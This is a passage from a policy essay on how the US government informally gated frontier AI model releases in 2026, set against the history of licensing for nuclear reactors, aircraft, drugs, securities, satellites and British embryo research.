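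The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay finds the reply weak because the rules do not treat sharing a finished program as this kind of export, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, recover source code from one. The essay also calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain", which seems fair. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in federal court on June 23.

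The government first let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again, and both models returned on July 1.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

It was unclear from the letter whether the administration was singling out Anthropic, with which it was already in a bitter dispute, or making policy for the whole industry. Lee (2026) answers this question in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* by pointing to what happened to OpenAI two weeks later.

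On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited access to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. RANE described the partners as vetted by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. A company that sends officials a list of its customers still chooses those customers. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

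The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House says it finished on August 1, but it did not publish the result. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on September 1 to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

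### The White House Accord

The administration's next document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public but only one page long. Six companies signed it with Trump on September 29. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu found a vague reference in it to future "laws or regulations". The people involved saw its purpose differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has opposed regulation, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

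The original text set no dates, but on December 3 the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines. By December 31, each is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Those controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. By January 31, 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

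Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The January standards are also internal, so two signatories could both comply while holding their models to very different limits. Microsoft is not one of the six signatories.

A task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the Accord. Its vice chairs include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, who argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Ferguson's role could matter if a signatory breaks a commitment, since the FTC polices deceptive claims, though it is unclear whether a promise to the White House counts as a claim to consumers. Michael's role means that one of Anthropic's main public opponents takes part in discussions of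 its compliance. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) adds that the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", so companies may hear different things from different officials.

### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and right say the United States acquired a de facto licensing system in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress on the left, concedes that no single step created such a system but argues that together the steps did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, describes the June order as "de facto involuntary licensing" in disguise.

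The label fits the two companies differently. Anthropic faced a formal requirement, since the letter said it needed a license to give foreigners access. OpenAI faced no legal prohibition and could have released GPT-5.6 widely on June 26, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market, and it waited for permission.

Two cases within a month are weak evidence of a system. The later Accord does not require the companies to seek approval for a release. Outsiders do not know what the August framework requires, so they cannot say whether the practice of June and July became a rule. "De facto licensing" accurately describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but it is less certain that the term fits the situation in December.

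### Rules, reasons and appeals

An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they have to do. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in late June that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, and even the administration did not seem to know. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) found that companies had to navigate "personalities and broader politics as much as policy".

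The government also gave little public explanation. Its June 12 letter did not specify what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent, and the fullest explanation came from an anonymous official. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the jailbreak in Fable with the weaknesses of other models that stayed on sale.

The evidence is mixed on whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the general public for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 to be cleared, so the delays were not very different. But Anthropic lost products that customers were already using, under a legal order, while OpenAI received a request before launch. The government might have had good technical grounds for this difference, or it might have been punishing a company it disliked. Without published criteria, the government cannot easily prove that its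 grounds were technical, and critics cannot prove that it was punishing Anthropic.

Smaller developers may fare worse than either company. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Just Security quotes lawyers at A&O Shearman who advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to secure the status. Just Security predicted that large firms would be comfortable with this discretion because they have the access to shape it. Three weeks later, some of them were uncomfortable with it, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, described some in the industry as yearning for Biden-style regulation.

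A developer has few ways to contest a government decision. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the usual court review of agency action, although judges can still hear claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge, because the company formally agreed to it.

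Congress has little part in this. The June order does not require a report to Congress, and several senators had to write to ask about the August framework, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress could hold hearings or cut off funding, but it would have no standard of its own for judging the decisions it reviewed.

### The case for executive action

Supporters of the administration's approach can argue that it is fast. The White House had an order in place about two months after the Mythos announcement, and Commerce stopped the two models with a single letter. An ordinary rulemaking would have taken far longer. Cooperation also lets the terms change as the models do. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

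There are also arguments for secrecy. Publishing a hacking benchmark would show attackers what the government fears most and help developers train models to pass it. Intelligence agencies may also know about foreign threats they cannot discuss publicly. If someone must decide quickly whether a dangerous model stays on the market, an elected president has a stronger democratic claim to make that decision than a company's chief executive.

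Even critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer and Anthropic both think the government should be able to block unsafe models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* values the June order for a different reason. The order starts to build a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, and a mandatory system would need such a test.

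These are good arguments for giving the executive branch an emergency power, but weaker ones for using it without a statute. Congress could authorize a temporary stop that takes effect the same day. Officials could keep the test questions secret while publishing which developers the rules cover, how long a review can last, who decides, and how to appeal. Being able to move quickly also did not give Commerce much foresight in June, when it acted only after Fable was already on the market.

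The Brennan Center raises a more practical concern, that the agencies may not be able to do the work. The administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies responsible for the benchmark. The order also does not settle what happens if the 30 days run out while the testers and the developer still disagree. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but after June 12 few would assume that it could do so safely.

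### Leverage and the export-control loophole

The most serious objection is that a president could abuse this power. The James Madison Institute warns that a checkpoint built with good intentions will "inevitably" become a political tool for whoever inherits it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It also fears secret demands about what models may output. Neither organization shows that any such abuse has occurred, but under the present arrangement the public might not find out if one had.

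A new AI statute would not automatically remove that leverage. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution article, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) favor licenses based on independent audits, with approval automatic after a set time. They argue that even this would achieve little if the president kept the export-control power he used against Anthropic. Commerce could still send a confidential letter the day after a developer received its license and take the model away. They therefore want Congress to hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of the AI framework.

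The danger they describe is real, because officials have already used the power in this way and the export statute will stay in force whatever Congress passes on AI. Their remedy needs care, though, because export controls also exist to keep American technology from foreign militaries, and a model that passes a domestic safety audit could still be unwise to sell to a hostile army. A narrower rule might leave ordinary export decisions alone and apply the AI framework's standards whenever an order would, in practice, withdraw a model from Americans. To address the same problem, the Center for American Progress would let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but with disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override "regardless of the authority used".

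## What did Congress require before private firms could build reactors, fly aircraft or sell drugs?

The controls on Fable and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 resembled licensing, but Congress had never passed a licensing law for AI. It does require private firms to get a federal agency's permission before they run a nuclear reactor, put an airliner into service or sell a new drug. Congress created these three systems for different reasons, and later had to fix each one after a disaster, a scandal or a near miss.

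### The first reactor licenses

At first, Congress did not let private firms use atomic energy commercially. A 1946 statute gave the government a virtual monopoly on the technology, run by a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) (Walker, 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*).

Congress reversed course eight years later with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which opened the field to companies but made it illegal to build or own a reactor without a license. The change came amid officials' fears that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, not in response to an accident. One AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race".

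The act had all eight parts of a framework. Applicants had to accept the AEC's safety standards and give it the technical data it needed. The AEC could revoke a license for a false statement or a violation, and anyone who willfully operated without a license faced up to five years in prison. People whose interests a decision affected could demand a hearing and then go to court. Licenses lasted at most 40 years, and the AEC could change their terms by issuing new rules.

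A company first needed a permit to build its reactor, then a license to load fuel and operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could grant the permit while safety questions remained open, as long as it had "reasonable assurance" that the company would resolve them. AEC staff and then a panel of outside experts reviewed each application before the commissioners decided. Reactors were too new and too varied for uniform standards, so the AEC judged them case by case. The panel's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

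### The Joint Committee's right to know

Congress also gave itself an unusual power to oversee the regulator. The 1946 act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine House members, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". The 1954 act extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which considers the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, reports that Senator Stuart Symington spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

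Senator Budd had no comparable duty to invoke against CAISI in 2026, but such a duty did not ensure that the AEC informed the Joint Committee in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert panel found too little evidence that the reactor could run there "without public hazard". The AEC did not tell the Joint Committee, which heard about the finding from a worried commissioner, Thomas Murray. When the committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only in confidence, and the committee refused. The commissioners approved the construction permit three to one, with Murray dissenting. The reactor, Fermi 1, partially melted down in 1966, though it released no dangerous amount of radiation outside the plant.

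The committee had not obtained the information through its statutory right, but it could respond by changing the law. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, wrote amendments that made the panel's reports public and required public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked both ideas, but Anderson attached them to an insurance bill the agency badly wanted, and Congress passed the package in 1957.

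The committee was worse at asking whether nuclear power should grow more slowly. Its members strongly favored the technology and often pressed the AEC to move faster. Other members of Congress had little basis for disagreeing, because the committee's 18 members saw secret data that the rest of Congress could not. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year. A similar committee for AI would need to include skeptics of the industry as well as people who understand it.

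### A cap on liability

Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and a General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless Congress acted. The insurance bill, which became the Price-Anderson Act, added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's liability. Walker notes that Anderson chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily", because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from a serious accident.

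The industry has since taken over most of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance, the owners' payments and a possible 5 percent surcharge add up to about $16.3 billion per accident. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

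In return for the cap, reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear accidents and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe one, which makes it much easier for victims to claim compensation. The arrangement worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Damage from a much larger accident could exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the American limit for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

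Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims might otherwise wait years for money that the company does not have. Both points would apply to a similar cap for AI developers. Making AI developers share payments, as reactor owners do, would give each one a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

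The 1954 act required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. This conflict became harder to manage as reactor orders surged. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. The average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months over the same period.

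The AEC was also moving money from safety research on existing reactor types to the development of fast breeders. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. They heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee, despite its duty to keep the committee informed. When the results became public, critics called for all 11 operating plants to close. The AEC then held hearings on emergency cooling that took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

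President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and it took effect the following January. The act split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Critics of nuclear power supported the split because they wanted a regulator that did not promote the industry, while President Nixon had supported it because he wanted an agency that could license plants faster during the oil crisis.

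The NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The agency is judging its own independence here, and the Three Mile Island accident happened only four years after it opened. Still, the AEC's secrecy about the cooling tests is good evidence that one agency should not both promote and regulate an industry. The Commerce Department, where the three main AI bills would put their regulator, also promotes American business. A separate agency would avoid that conflict but might struggle to find staff. The Joint Committee's advisers rejected a separate nuclear regulator in the 1950s mainly because too few people were qualified to run it.

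### Certificates for aircraft

Aviation industry leaders pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents and promoting aviation, so the department could end up investigating a crash that its own mistakes had helped cause.

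In 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Act moved these duties to a new authority, set up a separate board to investigate accidents, and brought airline fares and routes under federal control. Later reorganizations scattered the safety work among several bodies. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. It was the worst of a long series of such collisions. Kennedy, writing for History.com, counts 32 midair collisions involving passenger planes between 1938 and 1960, 22 of them fatal. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 brought the safety duties together in what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

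Accident investigation stayed outside the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents since 1967. The board cannot ground an aircraft or write a rule, but because it does not approve aircraft, it has no earlier approvals of its own to defend when it investigates a crash.

Before an airliner carries passengers, its maker needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which confirms that the factory can reproduce it reliably. Each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the airline and its pilots need certificates too. The maker must get further approval for a major change to an approved design.

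The FAA has long delegated some of this checking to people in the industry, and FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* calls this a vital part of the safety system since the 1920s. In 2003 Congress told the agency to create a way to certify whole design organizations. In response, the FAA set up a program in 2005 that lets a unit of Boeing employees approve Boeing's work on the government's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* cites a 2015 audit that found the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many certification staff it needed. In October 2018 Congress nonetheless told the agency to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

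### The 737 MAX

Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The FAA had spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX as an amendment to the previous 737 design. The long review did not help much when the reviewers lacked important facts. House investigators found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and insufficient oversight of the work the FAA had delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The FAA and the industry had also settled on letting manufacturers decide whether to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks.

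In December 2020, Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who do delegated work and repealed two of the streamlining provisions from 2018 (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). It also told the FAA to make safety management systems mandatory for manufacturers, which the agency did in 2024.

The FAA also took back some of the delegated work when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It later returned part of this authority, and Boeing and the agency began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that new products are taking longer than ever to win approval, partly because of the 2020 law.

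Congress reformed delegation rather than abolishing it, and European regulators use similar arrangements. The MAX case suggests that delegation is safe only if the regulator has enough experts to notice when a company's checkers have missed or hidden something. In most of the AI bills, the licensed assessors would be outside firms rather than the developer's own employees. This improves on Boeing's arrangement, but a firm that depends on a developer's fees may still hesitate to criticize that developer.

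### Drugs that could go on sale by default

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it, because federal law dealt mainly with false labels and contamination. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company tested the product's flavor but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

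A drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and the deaths helped it pass. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company did not need the FDA's approval, because its application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period, to a maximum of 180 days.

The weakness of this rule became clear after a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day clock. While the application was pending, doctors in Europe discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. By then it had given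 the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed research, which the 1938 act allowed with little supervision.

Congress changed the law that October to require a company to get the FDA's affirmative approval and to show through well-controlled studies that its drug was effective as well as safe. Researchers generally had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. The FDA also reviewed the medicines it had let onto the market since 1938, and found that more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products lacked good evidence that they worked.

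Drug approval took longer under the new system. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962 and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Both sides had a point. By the 1980s, patients with AIDS were protesting the delays.

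In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to meet target dates for its reviews. Review times fell by roughly half over the next decade. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the drug program, which raises concerns about the industry's influence. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed the data. The fee law expires every five years, so Congress has to revisit the arrangement each time.

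### What should happen when a deadline passes?

The automatic approval that Beier and MacCarthy propose for AI licenses would revive something like the 1938 rule. It would stop a regulator from blocking a model by ignoring the application. Officials have a reason to delay, because the public blames them for harmful products they approve but rarely notices useful ones they hold up.

Automatic approval can let a product through before anyone has examined it properly. Kelsey stopped thalidomide because she was persistent and the application had gaps. An AI regulator with a budget like CAISI's might miss its deadline if several developers applied in the same month. Automatic approval is reasonable when the government can withdraw a product before it does much harm, but dangerous when the harm would be sudden or permanent.

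The FDA now lets a company begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could similarly let a developer start a small trial with selected users unless the regulator objected, but require approval before a general release.

| | Reactors | Aircraft | Drugs, 1938–1962 | Drugs since 1962 |
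|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards? | AEC until 1975, then NRC | FAA | Congress and FDA | Congress and FDA |
| Who tests? | Mainly the applicant; government laboratories study wider safety questions | The manufacturer; FAA or delegated employees check | The company | The company; FDA reviews the data |
| Who can stop it? | AEC, later NRC | FAA | FDA, by objecting in time or withdrawing permission later | FDA, by refusing or withdrawing approval |
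| What if the regulator is late? | The plant waits | The aircraft waits | The company can sell the drug | The drug waits; the company can sue for a decision |

Companies in all three industries do most of the testing themselves, so AI developers testing their own models is less unusual than it sounds. But unlike those companies, AI developers have no regulator that can decide which tests count, demand the underlying data and refuse permission if the results are poor.

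### Where the comparison with AI fails

Dario Amodei and others have compared AI regulation to aviation regulation, but AI models differ from aircraft, reactors and drugs in ways that would make a permission requirement harder to design.

AI models change more after release than drugs or aircraft do. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, and an aircraft design changes slowly enough for the FAA to examine major alterations. A developer can update a model several times a year, or connect it to new tools that let it do things the original testers never considered. Requiring a new license for every change would be unworkable, but if regulators ignored changes, the first license would soon be meaningless. Congress compromised for medical devices in 2022 by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself, so that the maker can make those changes without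 applying again. This could work for routine updates to an AI model, but it is harder to plan for abilities that the developer does not expect.

Reviews could also take too long. The FAA spent five years on the MAX, long enough for several generations of AI models. Even a one-year review might end after the developer had replaced the model.

Models also cost almost nothing to copy. The 1954 act kept all enriched uranium and plutonium in government ownership, so the AEC controlled something that every reactor needed, and the FAA can ground individual planes. But once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, no regulator can collect the copies. This strengthens the case for checking a dangerous model before its weights leave the company, and for requiring good security even if the company never plans to release them. When a model stays on the developer's computers, withdrawing it is much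 easier than recalling a drug from thousands of pharmacies. Anthropic, for example, was able to turn off Fable for everyone.

Finally, AI lacks settled tests. Engineers know how to measure the strength of a wing, and drug companies test a medicine for a particular disease. But a general-purpose model has many uses, and researchers still disagree about how to measure many of its dangerous abilities. This is a serious objection to copying today's FAA or FDA, but a weaker one to having any licensing system. The AEC licensed its first reactors before it had uniform standards, and the 1938 drug law came before regulators had worked out what a good clinical trial required. But without settled tests, a license depends heavily on officials' judgment. The fast breeder near Detroit shows why officials should have to publish their experts' advice before they decide.

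## Which past frameworks relied on disclosure, new public bodies or no statute at all?

Congress has also governed important industries without requiring approval for each product. In 1933 it required companies selling shares to disclose information about themselves, and in 1962 it set up a private satellite company and let the president choose some of its directors. It never passed a general law on genetic engineering, so federal agencies used powers they already had. Britain, however, chose to license fertility treatment and embryo research, but only after a long public inquiry.

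| Case | Starting point | National rules | Time between | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Organized share trading in New York, 1792 | Securities Act, 1933 | 141 years | Private auditors, under a public board since 2002 |
| Communications satellites | First satellite to relay a voice message, 1958 | Communications Satellite Act, 1962 | 4 years | Mainly the Federal Communications Commission |
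| Embryo research in Britain | First birth by in vitro fertilization, 1978 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1990 | 12 years | A licensing authority with a lay majority |
| Genetic engineering | First engineered bacteria, 1973 | Research guidelines, 1976; Coordinated Framework, 1986 | 3 and 13 years | The agency funding the research, then three product regulators |

### Disclosure to investors

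In 1911 Kansas began requiring companies to get a state official's permission before selling shares there, and many states copied it. Promoters could avoid these laws by selling through the mail from another state. After the crash of 1929, Congress rejected national control over investment on the Kansas model and relied instead on disclosure, or what Wexler (1975) calls the "glaring light of publicity".

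The *Securities Act of 1933* required companies selling shares to provide "full and fair disclosure" by filing a registration statement with the Federal Trade Commission and giving buyers a prospectus. The commission could stop a sale if the statement was false or incomplete, but not because the shares were a bad investment. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to take over this work, and extended the reporting duties to companies whose shares already traded on exchanges.

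The first draft of the 1933 act did not require audits of companies' figures, and later drafts considered using government accountants, according to the SEC Historical Society's *1930's New Foundations*. Congress settled on private accountants, hired and paid by the companies they audited. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, the head of the New York accountants' society answered, "Our conscience." Forty-five years later, there was still no consensus about what Congress had expected these auditors to do, according to the foreword to Wiesen's *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (1978).

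Platt (2024) studies how officials administered the law and calls the usual history an "origin myth." That history credits a few brilliant lawyers with writing a law so good that it has hardly changed since. The auditors' story supports Platt's approach, because it was hard to tell from the text of the act how well they would do the job.

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing a valuable client if it was strict. The big accounting firms also reviewed one another, and a month after the bankruptcy Andersen announced that a rival, Deloitte & Touche, had given it a clean report.

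Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body whose five members the SEC appoints. Only two of them may be certified accountants. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can fine or bar them, and compulsory fees pay for its work. The act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and it required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor.

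The audited company still pays its auditor, and the problem persists. The board's staff found that in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits, and a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. But before 2002, nobody outside the profession regularly collected such figures. Under most of the AI bills, developers would hire licensed verifiers in much the same way. Congress could decide who inspects those verifiers without waiting nearly 70 years, as it did with auditors.

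Disclosure won acceptance partly because it left business decisions to companies and investment decisions to investors. It works less well for people who aren't part of the transaction. An investor who reads about a risk can refuse to buy, but a hospital patient can't avoid an AI-assisted cyberattack by reading the developer's safety report. For catastrophic risk, disclosure is useful mainly if a regulator or court can act on the information.

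### A private satellite company with public directors

AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, launched its Telstar satellite in July 1962, and Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* the next month. Congress could not easily leave satellite communications to the market, because a commercial system would need government rockets, radio frequencies and agreements with foreign countries.

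The dispute was over whether ownership should be private, as Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma wanted, or public, as Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted. One argument for public ownership was that taxpayers had already paid for nearly all the technology. Kefauver's allies filibustered, and the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927.

The compromise was a private, profit-making company, soon known as Comsat, with 15 directors. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. Lee Loevinger, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, remembered suggesting that the president appoint some directors. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he thought the idea had probably done as much as anything to break the deadlock, but warned that his memory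 of the period was patchy.

The act gave the three directors no separate powers. Each had one vote, like everyone else on the board, with no veto and no special duty to report to the president. The attorney general decided in 1962 that they held private rather than public offices. Schrader (1965), in *The Communications Satellite Corporation*, found some evidence that Congress saw them as fiduciaries of the company. A fiduciary has to act in the company's interest, so a director who thought a decision was profitable but bad for the country would have been in a difficult position.

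Schrader expected the three to hold the balance of power between the two groups of six. This power would matter only if the groups often disagreed. Jerome Breslow, who joined the company's staff in 1966 and later became its corporate secretary, recalled that the board nearly always worked by consensus (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Jerome Breslow*, 1984). The one major dissent he could remember, over a partnership with IBM, came from a company executive.

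The presidential directors had good access to information. For years Comsat's managers could not spend more than $100,000 without going to the board, so all 15 directors saw far more detail than most directors do. But the president did not choose specialists in supervising a satellite company. Lyndon Johnson's appointees included Frederic Donner of General Motors and George Meany, the country's most prominent labor leader, and Gerald Ford announced in 1975 that he would nominate both men (White House, 1975). Loevinger had never expected to predict whom presidents would pick, and he came to think it "an illusion" that an institutional arrangement could protect one particular interest for long.

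Most of the public control came from other parts of the act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated Comsat's rates, approved its technical plans and ground stations, and had to agree before the company borrowed money or issued more shares. In 1963 the FCC approved a $600,000 loan but reserved $500,000 of it for research and design, and the company complained that the commission was doing the directors' job. The attorney general could take Comsat to court for straying from the purposes of the act. The company, the FCC and the president all had to report to Congress every year.

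Congress had also put Comsat's main customers and competitors on its board. AT&T owned 29 percent of the shares in 1964 and had a large investment in undersea cables. In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, Levin (1965) worried that AT&T might slow down satellites to protect those cables, or push Comsat toward the low-orbit system AT&T preferred. In 1965 Comsat launched a high-orbit satellite instead. AT&T's executives did help persuade European telephone authorities to take the new company seriously. The conflict of interest ended in 1973, when AT&T sold its shares after the FCC made the sale a condition of AT&T's wider involvement in domestic satellites.

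The act left those domestic systems largely unsettled. The television network ABC proposed one in the mid-1960s, but the FCC did not decide who could run them until 1972.

Abdul El-Sayed's plan to put public directors on AI companies' boards has a closer precedent in Comsat than in the Norwegian and Federal Reserve examples his campaign used. Comsat suggests that a minority of public directors can learn a lot about a company without controlling it. El-Sayed proposes a public majority, which would have more power but was not tried at Comsat. Even with a majority, Congress would have to state whether the directors owed their first duty to the company or to the public.

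### Britain's twelve years of argument

In vitro fertilization (IVF) joins an egg and sperm outside the body. British law hardly regulated it when Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in July 1978. Lord Glenarthur, a health minister, later told the House of Lords that the birth had caused wonder and "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead" (Hansard, 1984).

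The government responded in July 1982 by setting up a committee of 16 people under Mary Warnock, a philosopher. Its members included doctors and scientists, as well as lawyers, social workers and a theologian. The committee took evidence from the public and two years later recommended allowing IVF and embryo research under strict controls. Researchers would need a license from a new statutory body with "substantial lay representation", and could not keep an embryo alive beyond 14 days.

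The committee chose 14 days because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that point, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. People who believe that life deserves full protection from conception had no reason to accept this, and three of the committee's own members opposed all embryo research. But the limit was easy to understand, and an inspector could check compliance by counting the days.

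The dispute over embryo research continued after the report. In early 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned the research, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme to show that researchers could follow rules. The government consulted the public again in 1986. It eventually introduced its own bill with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other licensing it, and let members vote without party instructions. In April 1990 the Commons chose licensing by 364 votes to 193.

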